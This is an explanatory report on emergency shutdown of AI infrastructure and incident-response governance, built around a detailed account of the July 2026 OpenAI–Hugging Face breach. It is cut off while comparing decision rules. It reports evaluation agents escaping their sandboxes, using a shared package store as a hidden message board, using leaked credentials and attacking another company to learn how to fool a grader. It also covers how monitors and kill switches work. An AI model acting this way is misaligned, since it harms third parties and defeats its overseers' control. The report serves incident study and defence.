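# Emergency lockdown of AI infrastructure under attack, and who decides to involve national authorities

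## What is under attack, and the three decisions a response involves

Companies train and run large AI models in data centres that can link tens of thousands of specialised processors. AI infrastructure consists of these data centres and the stored models, passwords, shared software, monitoring systems, power and cooling they depend on. When an attacker gets in, the company has to choose what to switch off, often before anyone knows how far the attack has spread. The most drastic option is an emergency lockdown, in which the company stops workloads, cuts networks, revokes credentials and seals its models across a whole environment. Governments have a stake in that choice because a stolen model may end up with a hostile state, and an attack can spread from one company's systems to those of other firms and public bodies.

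Most planning for such emergencies assumed a human attacker. Then in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code or access a network.) Three months later, US agencies published guidance on incidents in which the AI itself does the damage.

### The parts of AI infrastructure

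*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone holds the processors that train models and answer users' requests. The storage zone holds the datasets and the finished models. The access zone connects to the outside world, checks who is logging in and routes requests inward. The management zone schedules jobs, administers identities, keeps logs and houses most of the monitoring. The draft leaves the building, the power supply and the cooling to a separate project, but an attacker could target those too.

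Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are an obvious target. Anyone with a copy can run the model elsewhere, where the developer cannot monitor it. Copying the weights does not alter the original file, as SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024, so the company may not notice the theft. A lockdown can prevent further copying but cannot recover a copy that has already been taken. An attacker may instead tamper with the weights and corrupt whatever depends on the model. A study by the think tank RAND and the security company Irregular counted 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. A later RAND study found 44 ways to get at "algorithmic insights", the research knowledge used to build a model. This knowledge is distributed, so it cannot be protected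 by securing a single location.

An intruder who controls the compute, or processors, can run models at the company's expense and outside its monitoring. Other attackers may only want to stop the processors. Guo and Tomlinson note that one machine's failure can cascade and halt a weeks-long training run. They also say that hardware at this scale fails daily, sometimes hourly, so the first signs of sabotage may look like routine failures.

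An attacker can use credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) to move from one part of the system to the next. NIST's general manual on incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of an intruder who steals credentials from an office network and uses them to make industrial control systems shut down or destroy physical equipment. Servers also have a small separate processor, below the ordinary layer of control, that lets administrators restart and reconfigure them remotely. Guo and Tomlinson warn that firmware at this level survives reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. A responder who wipes a machine may therefore leave the intruder in place.

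AI developers build on the same open-source libraries and download models from the same few platforms, so one poisoned component can reach many companies at once. In 2024 a criminal group called NullBulge planted malicious code in repositories on Hugging Face and on GitHub, the code-hosting site. A company that finds such code can remove it from its own systems, but it cannot contain the attack at other companies.

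An attacker who disables the monitoring gains time, and the responders lose evidence they need for every later decision. Under US guidance, losing a monitor is therefore an emergency in itself. The Vanguard USA reports that operators should have a shutdown policy ready for monitor outages and tampering, as well as for misbehaving agents.

### Three kinds of attack

The most familiar kind of attack is intrusion from outside, in which a person, criminal group or state gets in through the network or a supplier. In December 2022, for example, attackers inserted a malicious package called torchtriton into the supply chain of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models.

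A physical attack targets the building and the plant. The clearest example is the drone strikes on data centres in March 2026. Intrusion can also cause physical damage, so the two categories overlap. A lawyers' article on Mondaq describes how someone who tampers with cooling controls, possibly without ever coming near the site, could disable the chillers and overheat a cluster of processors. Cutting networks may help against such tampering but does nothing against a drone.

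The third kind is an attack by the operator's own agents, as in the Hugging Face breach. Guo and Tomlinson class agents as insiders, alongside employees and contractors, because they work with access that the company gave them. How often this happens is disputed. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. His own tally is over 80, but he sells security services and does not show how he counted, so the lower figure is safer to use.

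An AI's involvement does not show which kind of attack is under way. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists several roles that AI can play in an incident, including as a force multiplier for a human attacker, up to running a whole campaign autonomously. To the defender, a criminal's agent may look much the same as a stray agent from a laboratory.

### Target and source

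On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies write "SI", for "super intelligence", because an executive order requires them to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

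In a cybersecurity incident, the system is the target. US law, as Nelson and colleagues reproduce it, defines such an incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardizes the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. The definition also covers a violation, or imminent threat of violation, of law, security policy or acceptable-use rules.

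An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers measures, explicit or implicit, that define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. In the National Law Review's account of the contrast the agencies draw, the AI system is the source of this kind of incident. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

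One event can meet both definitions. When an agent breaks out of a test and into another company's servers, the laboratory has a control incident and the other company has a cybersecurity incident. But some control incidents involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery.

Loss of control is a larger claim than either. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. If an agent exceeds its task and the operator stops it ten minutes later, that is a control incident but not a loss of control, because human oversight still worked.

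The agencies call an action "uninstructed" when neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in, for example, a web page, and an agent reads and obeys them. The agencies also exclude actions caused by a backdoor deliberately built into a model.

The definition is meant to identify cases where the agent itself departed from its mandate. A hijacked agent is better understood as a system that someone has compromised, even though the operator never wanted the action. NIST staff had already classified it that way in May 2026, when *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) grouped prompt injection with model theft and data poisoning, as attacks in which AI is "the object". The paper's other category, in which AI is "the subject", is broader than the October definition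 because it covers misuse as well as malfunction. It would include state hackers directing a commercial model through a set of accounts, but this would not be a control incident, because the hackers gave the model its instructions.

The remedy also depends on the cause. If an outsider misled the agent, the responders have to find the planted text and block the route it came in by, and agents that never read it are probably behaving as usual. If the agent acted on its own, every other copy of the same model is suspect. The October guidance tells operators to pause similar agents and check them for involvement or for the same control failure.

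TechRadar's contributor objects that the definition leaves a gap, since a hijacked agent can do as much harm as a rogue one but fall outside the guidance. The gap is real but smaller than he suggests, because the ordinary rules for cybersecurity incidents still apply to the hijacking. He is more convincing when he advises organisations to report an agent's entry into their systems as an intrusion, since that is what they see, whatever the cause.

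During an attack, responders may be unable to tell which case they are dealing with. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which summarises a May 2026 NIST workshop, reports that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised agent actions. For example, network monitoring shows a valid token and a file transfer, but not what the agent read and reasoned beforehand, which would explain them. If a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor holds that record. Running the agent again may not help, since a model can produce different outputs under similar conditions.

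Some cases stay ambiguous even afterwards. In a set of cyber evaluations that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the company had told its models that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet, and the models reached real organisations. It is unclear whether the models were acting on instructions, because the operator had set up an exercise in attacking, but not against those targets. The agencies list the exploitation of "a weakness introduced by human error" among their examples of control incidents, which only partly settles how to classify this case. In most emergencies, responders will have to contain the incident before they can classify it.

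### The response cycle

Security teams handle incidents in a standard order, and the October guidance groups its ten practices into five stages. To prepare, an operator restricts what each agent can reach, builds the means to stop it and rehearses using them. To detect, it watches for activity outside the intended limits and tests whether its monitors can be trusted. To respond, it preserves evidence, shuts down the affected agents and revokes the credentials they obtained. To recover, it rebuilds from verified copies and confirms that containment works before restarting anything. It reports to affected parties, the government and the public throughout the other stages. According to Nelson and colleagues, NIST's 2012 manual presented incident response as a loop run by a separate team, when most incidents were narrow and a team could usually finish within a day or two. Recovery now often takes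 weeks or months, and the 2025 edition spreads the work across the whole organisation, though even this approach may not suit AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in the NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may move faster than human responders. NIST itself acknowledges that life cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete".

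### Three decisions

This cycle includes three decisions that are easy to mistake for one: whether to lock down, whether to tell national authorities (a state's police, cyber, intelligence and regulatory agencies), and whether to bring in national leaders (the head of government, ministers and their crisis committees). Different people can make these decisions, at different times and on different evidence.

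The operator normally decides on a lockdown, though it may let software decide the first steps. The October guidance recommends shutting down affected agents automatically. Little evidence is needed to begin, and a monitor that has stopped reporting may be enough. Restarting takes more, since the guidance says senior leadership should first be satisfied with the level of risk. Weak evidence can also lead a company to shut down too much. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations which fail to grasp the scope of an AI incident may resort to "excessive system-wide suspension". A company can also do too little, because an agent may have access to many connected services, and isolating the one machine it runs on may not stop it.

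Telling the authorities is partly a legal question, so it matters how the company classifies the incident. Under the October guidance, an operator first meets its legal reporting duties, including those for cybersecurity incidents, and then voluntarily shares AI-specific information with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. If an agent makes an unauthorised payment but no system is compromised, only the voluntary part might apply. Notification can also come long after a breach. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach that reached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency. A company may also have much to report when it has nothing left to lock down, for example after a thief has taken a copy of the weights.

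The ten practices don't cover escalation above the agencies. Officials mostly decide whether to tell a minister or president about an incident. The technical cause matters less to that decision than whether essential services are in danger, whether a foreign state is behind the attack, and whether another government is owed an explanation. The decision need not come last, because an intelligence service that learns of stolen weights from its own sources could brief a minister before the company knows of the theft.

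## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before OpenAI realised, on 20 July, that its agents were involved. OpenAI staff had noticed agents exceeding their limits three times before, in May, in June and at the start of July. OpenAI reports a pause only after the third time, lasting about two days.

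Most of what the public knows about these decisions, including who at OpenAI knew what, comes from OpenAI itself. On 26 August the company published the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which includes a table of events timed to the minute. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a review of the agents' behaviour on the same day, but OpenAI had set the review's scope and excluded its own response.

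### Early signs in May and June

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to separate them from the internet and from one another. Many of these agents installed software from Artifactory, a package store made by the company JFrog and run by OpenAI on its own servers. The agents shared a login to the store and found that they could write to it, which gave them an unintended way to leave messages for one another.

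The incident began on 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a broken task, which depended on online documents it could not open. The agent tried to reach them through Artifactory and failed, but left a file behind. On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing file, left a note asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until agents were using the store as a message board. On 26 May agents got onto the internet through Artifactory for the first time. OpenAI writes that around then an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say how the team responded.

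On the same day, agents created repositories on Hugging Face using login tokens that its users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. Still, it showed more than six weeks before the breach that agents stuck on a task might turn to Hugging Face and use other people's credentials there. OpenAI does not report having told Hugging Face at the time, though it may have found the traces only later, when it reconstructed events.

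OpenAI began training a new experimental model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The company wanted this model to be highly persistent. The message board and the route to the internet were both open while the model trained, and it later drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

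On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The next day, a Saturday, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

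This was the clearest missed chance, because the responders had already found the right evaluation and the right service. OpenAI does not explain the advice. The staff may have thought the scanning was part of the evaluation, since it was meant to test hacking skill. They also seem not to have known how much access the agents had gained, since OpenAI says it discovered the administrator-level compromise on 5 July.

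Stopping that run would probably not have prevented the breach by itself, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs and got out through a different flaw. But it would have cut short about a week of administrator access and required someone to decide whether it was safe to start again.

### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and brought it down. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents had taken over the whole service. They took Artifactory offline that day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July (all times are UTC), less than five and a half hours after opening a security incident. They also removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the weak points the agents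 had used and restricted the requests agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

OpenAI handled this as a software fault. Once the fixes had addressed the flaw, there was no obvious reason to wait. The company does not report trying at this point to find out why its agents had seized the service or whether they would try again. The US agencies did not advise checking similar agents until October.

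OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that time, or how much the agents' communication mattered. Yet a team had seen the board in May, and responders had described it on 27 June. OpenAI does not name whoever approved the restart.

The METR and Redwood review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that in the restart OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. The earliest agents in the review's data started at about 21:00 on 7 July. According to OpenAI's event table, agents reached the public internet roughly three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July. By that afternoon they also had a new message board.

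OpenAI reports no alert between then and 19 July. As far as its report shows, nobody at the company knew during those eleven days that the agents had escaped, so nobody could decide how to respond.

### Hugging Face's response

On 10 July an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face logins and posted them to the board. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, another intrusion step extracted confidential configuration data from a Hugging Face production server, and less than twelve hours later agents were running their own commands there. By the end they had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and had copied four private code repositories.

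Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with monitoring that used AI to sort real signals from noise. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the entry points, removed the attacker's foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It had cut off the agents by 13 July. Containment also required outside help, because the agents were working partly from a customer's environment hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company. Wijk and colleagues report that Hugging Face contacted Modal to have the agents locked out. Modal's own platform was not compromised.

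The disclosure gives no time for the first alert, so it does not show how quickly Hugging Face reacted to it. One listed improvement is that a severe signal now pages a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". The agents spread through several internal clusters over a weekend, so weekend cover may have been weak, although Hugging Face does not say so.

Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July. The company described an attack that an autonomous agent system had carried out from end to end, and acknowledged that it did not know which model was behind the attack. It also said it had reported the incident to "law enforcement agencies", but did not name them or give a date. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* identifies the FBI as one of them and places the contact before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

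Hugging Face went to the police knowing little more than that someone had broken in and taken credentials. It could not tell whether the attacker was a criminal, a state or a company's runaway test, and it was still working out whether customer data was affected. OpenAI had a harder problem, because it first had to recognize that an evaluation that had gone wrong was an attack on someone else.

### How OpenAI made the connection

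On 17 July (Willison lists it under 16 July), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The public disclosure had described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and an agent framework apparently built for security research. This description fitted OpenAI's evaluations, though it would also have fitted other operators. OpenAI also knew that its agents had taken over an internal service less than two weeks earlier. OpenAI does not report trying to compare the description with its own runs at this stage.

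Hugging Face had evidence pointing to OpenAI, because its investigation turned up the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI does not specify when Hugging Face noticed the address or understood whose it was. If the two companies had compared technical evidence on 17 July, they might have made the link three days sooner, and OpenAI might have stopped its agents before they did further damage inside OpenAI's network.

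Hugging Face had locked the agents out, but OpenAI had not stopped them. On 13 July agents had stolen a signing key that let them create administrator credentials for Artifactory, and OpenAI had not noticed. Agents from another unreleased OpenAI model later found key material and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to get administrator access again on 19 July.

That day, a Sunday, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 about unusual activity related to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37. OpenAI describes this as "shortly after" it investigated the alert, but according to its own table, it was five and a half hours after the alert itself. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. The first of these events is listed at 14:43, so stopping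 the runs within two and a half hours of the alert would have preceded all three. Agents solved the evaluation's challenge at 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own breach. The OpenAI server address and an outside storage account that the agents had used also matched those in the breach. OpenAI learned from this exchange that its own agents were the intruders.

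OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The day before, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) had attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, based on Hugging Face's account.

### Shutting down the model

OpenAI could block the evaluation faster than it could withdraw the model. On 20 July it prevented ExploitGym from running, cut off the research sandboxes' outbound network access and removed Artifactory from that environment. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the corresponding weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference (running a model to produce output) related to the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) in the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

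The dates of 23 and 25 July are hard to reconcile, because if every workload had stopped by the 23rd, little should have been left to stop two days later. OpenAI says the workloads "were reported shut down", and the checkpoint found on 29 July shows that those reports were incomplete. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had no complete list of where versions of the model were running, though it does not say so. It also gives no separate shutdown date for the other unreleased model, whose agents had regained administrator access on 19 July.

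The table lists the main intervals, calculated from the dates and times in the companies' accounts. Where a source gives only a date, the interval is in whole days.

| From | To | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| First note between agents, 12 May | On-call staff advise against the need to stop, 27 June | 46 days |
| That advice, 27 June | First confirmed data taken from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | 14 days |
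| OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations, 7 July | First confirmed data taken from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | 4 days |
| First confirmed data taken, 11 July, 04:38 | Last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction, 13 July, 14:14 | 2 days 10 hours |
| Last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction | OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 5 days 22 hours |
| OpenAI's alert | Responders begin stopping the runs, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
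| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI makes the link | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the model, 25 July | 5 days |
| OpenAI makes the link | OpenAI shuts down the further checkpoint, 29 July | 9 days |

Better detection would have shortened only some of these intervals. By OpenAI's own retrospective estimate, the monitoring it has since deployed, which examines a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Earlier paging would have helped only if the people paged had acted, and on 27 June responders received an alert but let the run continue. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

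### What the outside reviewers could check

METR studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models, and Redwood Research works on AI safety. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They were not paid but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of the persistent research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells, running with its cyber safeguards switched off.

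The reviewers had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the reviewers gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Individual anecdotes deserve more caution than the broad findings, which draw on a lot of data.

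Their review contains little about OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation process, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its repair plans. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The review therefore neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's account of the 27 June alert or of anything it did after 19 July. The section on the restart mostly repeats what OpenAI told the reviewers.

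OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The reviewers write that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They acknowledge that they made some drafting choices to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident. Failing that, the commenter wanted a law to compel such access after sufficiently severe incidents. The objection is fair for the decisions at issue here, because no outsider has published a check of them.

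### Where the accounts differ

The largest disagreement is about motive. Hugging Face concluded in its later technical timeline that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI likewise says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the required answers within hours of setting up their main board. But the agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained the answers. On this reading, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it.

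The reviewers have better evidence of the agents' motive because they could examine the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from traces of the intrusion. If the reviewers are right, keeping the solutions out of reach would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

The reviewers also report that at about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. OpenAI's timeline leaves this out. The reviewers think that some outside process killed the agents, but do not know what it was. The attack had therefore already weakened when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, though these still copied private source code in the meantime. Either a technical accident slowed the attack more than any decision at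 OpenAI did, or somebody there ended those runs and the company's account omits it.

Accounts differ on how long the attack lasted, mostly because they count different things. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction, as Schneier reproduces it, covers about 17,600 actions from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. It draws on logs from a sandbox the agents used, so it probably includes preparations made before they broke in. This is why noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives four and a half days, while The Decoder gives two and a half. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's technical report (Fortune, 2026), so agreement between the two companies is weaker confirmation than it looks.

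The number of other victims is less certain. The Decoder, citing an update from OpenAI, reported compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI's August report describes two cases in detail, one involving an account on a storage platform it calls "Organization 1" and the other involving the customer's application on Modal. It also mentions "limited instances" of access to third parties.

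### What US authorities knew

OpenAI's report lists several organisations that the company informed or worked with, including Hugging Face, JFrog, the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood. It does not mention notifying any public authority. Hugging Face had reported the incident to law enforcement before OpenAI found the connection, so that first report could not have identified OpenAI as the source.

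Neither company's account gives the date US authorities learned of OpenAI's role or identifies who told them. Someone at OpenAI or Hugging Face may have called the FBI on 20 July, as soon as the credentials matched, or officials may have found out from OpenAI's public post on 21 July.

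## When to stop, and who in the company may order it

On 27 June OpenAI's responders correctly traced an alert to an evaluation and let the evaluation keep running. The company has since built faster alarms and a faster off switch, but a person or a program still has to decide to use it, often before anyone knows what is happening. Stopping needlessly wastes work and money, but stopping late gives the attacker more time. A company can settle much of this in advance by setting how long responders may investigate and who may order a stop on their own authority.

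### From an alert to a declared incident

Most alerts are harmless, so responders start with triage, checking whether the event is real and how much damage it could do. They then give it a severity level, which determines whom they notify and what they do next. At the higher levels, the system sends an urgent call, or page, to whoever is on duty. Someone then decides whether to stop the activity and whether to declare an incident. Declaring an incident usually brings in a larger team under one leader.

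OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's procedures as of May 2026. An alert could come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then followed an AI Safety Incident Response Plan to decide whether the event counted as an incident, how severe it was and which teams to notify. OpenAI had a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and the July breach arguably fell under both because the intruder was a misbehaving model. In its August report, OpenAI acknowledged that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or security categories, and that handling it can take several specialist teams.

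*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), published by the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, offers a template for other companies. In its sample table, an incident commander is accountable for both declaring an incident and taking a model offline, and engineers carry out the work. The commander informs the lawyers of the declaration but consults them about taking the model offline. On a weekend, that consultation could take longer than the technical work. A company that adopts the template would do well to get legal advice in advance on the kinds of stop it expects to make.

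The template also includes measures short of a full stop. Engineers can disable an agent's tools, go back to an earlier version of the model, limit the rate of requests or require a human to approve each action. The commander can order these while the facts are still unclear.

### OpenAI's rules after the breach

When a monitor picks up worrying activity, OpenAI now aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour, who may end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

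Anyone who wants to continue the runs must now justify doing so. Under this rule, responders on 19 July would have paused the runs within about an hour of the alert, even if the notification and the check had each taken the full 30 minutes. That would have been before any of the agents' further intrusions that afternoon.

It is less clear that the rule would have stopped the run on 27 June. The responders seem to have thought that alert was real but did not require a stop. A rule about false alarms doesn't cover real ones that staff find tolerable, and staff will tolerate a lot in a test where agents are supposed to hack. To cover those, a company needs a list of behaviours that count as severe whatever the explanation.

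OpenAI was still writing such a list in August. Its planned triggers included attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, and responders had seen signs of both by 27 June. The company also had yet to clarify who had the recognised authority to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties or approve a restart. It was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page soon enough, but this would not help if a responder answered and made the wrong decision.

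### Faster alarms and a faster off switch

OpenAI monitors its models in layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, then reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can read the whole transcript before the system alerts a person. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through these layers, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point where the agents involved escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the point where they breached Hugging Face.

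The replay is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI knew what the system ought to find. The figure of "more than 30 hours" is also odd, because after the July restart agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, three days before the breach. OpenAI seems to have counted from a later escape, perhaps the one on the night of 9 July. It is unclear whether the new monitors would have caught the earlier access.

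A live case in September is better evidence. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. On 19 July, responders had taken more than five hours to go from an alert to the first stop.

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced a central off switch for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job gets an identifier when it starts. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. A monitoring system can itself mark the job as terminated, and the software then refuses all further requests.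 The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions to save time, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. OpenAI put the check in the software running the model because researchers keep changing the code of their own jobs, so a safeguard in that code would be unreliable.

The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the instruction. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that someone or something must first notice the problem and decide to act, and that the rest of the job's code may keep running without the model. A program that agents had already planted on another company's server would also keep running. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to end jobs, or how many of those stops followed false alerts, so outsiders can't judge whether it stops jobs too readily or too seldom.

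If Control Room fails, models get no permission to produce output. That rule already covered research on frontier models in November and would extend to other research within days, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, from the Russian-language outlet The Insider. An attacker could not free the agents by disabling Control Room, but could halt OpenAI's research that way. OpenAI has accepted some risk of needless stops so that its models never run unsupervised.

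OpenAI has also made one decision to stop in advance, so nobody has to argue about severity while agents are escaping. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and release to customers. Models now train in an environment with no internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

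### When to investigate first

Few alarms are that clear. For the others, responders can use a simple calculation to work out how long they can reasonably investigate. Suppose that a stop costs C, a real attack does h of harm per hour, the alarm is real with probability p, and t hours of inquiry will establish whether it is real.

A company that stops at once pays C whether or not the attack is real. A company that investigates first pays C only if the attack is real, but then it also suffers the harm done during the inquiry. Its expected cost is p(C + h·t). Investigating first is cheaper when that is less than C, which rearranges to:

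t < (1 − p)C / (p·h)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a stop costs $2 million, the alarm has a 50% chance of being real, and a real attack does $4 million of harm an hour. The company can then investigate for up to half an hour before stopping. If the alarm has only a 10% chance of being real and the harm is $1 million an hour, it can investigate for up to 18 hours. If these were the only considerations, a half-hour limit would be about right in the first case and far too short in the second.

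Harm often does not build up steadily, though. A thief copying model weights does little damage until the copy is complete, and then the loss is permanent. If the weights are worth $1 billion and a real thief has a 1% chance of finishing in any given hour, the expected harm is roughly $10 million an hour for the first few hours. If stopping costs $2 million and there is a 10% chance that the alarm is real, the time available falls to less than two hours.

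Responders can also investigate and reach the wrong conclusion, as they did on 27 June. In the earlier case with an 18-hour limit, the limit falls to about eight hours if the investigation wrongly clears one real attack in five and each attack it clears goes on to cost another $50 million. If the investigation is unreliable enough, it is not worth holding at all.

The most important assumption is that a stop costs the same however long it lasts. That may hold for a training run that loses days of progress when interrupted. But engineers can pause many jobs and resume them with little loss, so a pause costs only the idle time, at c per hour. Pausing during the inquiry then costs c·t, while letting the job run adds an expected cost of p·h·t. Pausing first is therefore better whenever c is less than p·h, regardless of how long the inquiry takes. In the 18-hour example, the company should pause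 at once if idle time costs it less than $100,000 an hour.

By this reasoning, OpenAI's rule of checking for up to 30 minutes and then pausing makes sense for jobs that are disruptive to interrupt, which a single evaluation rarely is. Since Control Room can act on individual jobs, responders could pause a suspect evaluation first and check afterwards. The main argument against doing this every time is that researchers who lose work to false alarms may push for less sensitive monitors.

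### One person's word or everyone's agreement

Even with good thresholds, people will disagree about whether an alarm is real. A company can let any one of several people order a stop, or it can require some or all of them to agree.

Suppose there are five such people, each judging independently. Each has a 2% chance of wanting to stop over a harmless alarm and a 40% chance of missing a real attack. The rules then compare as follows.

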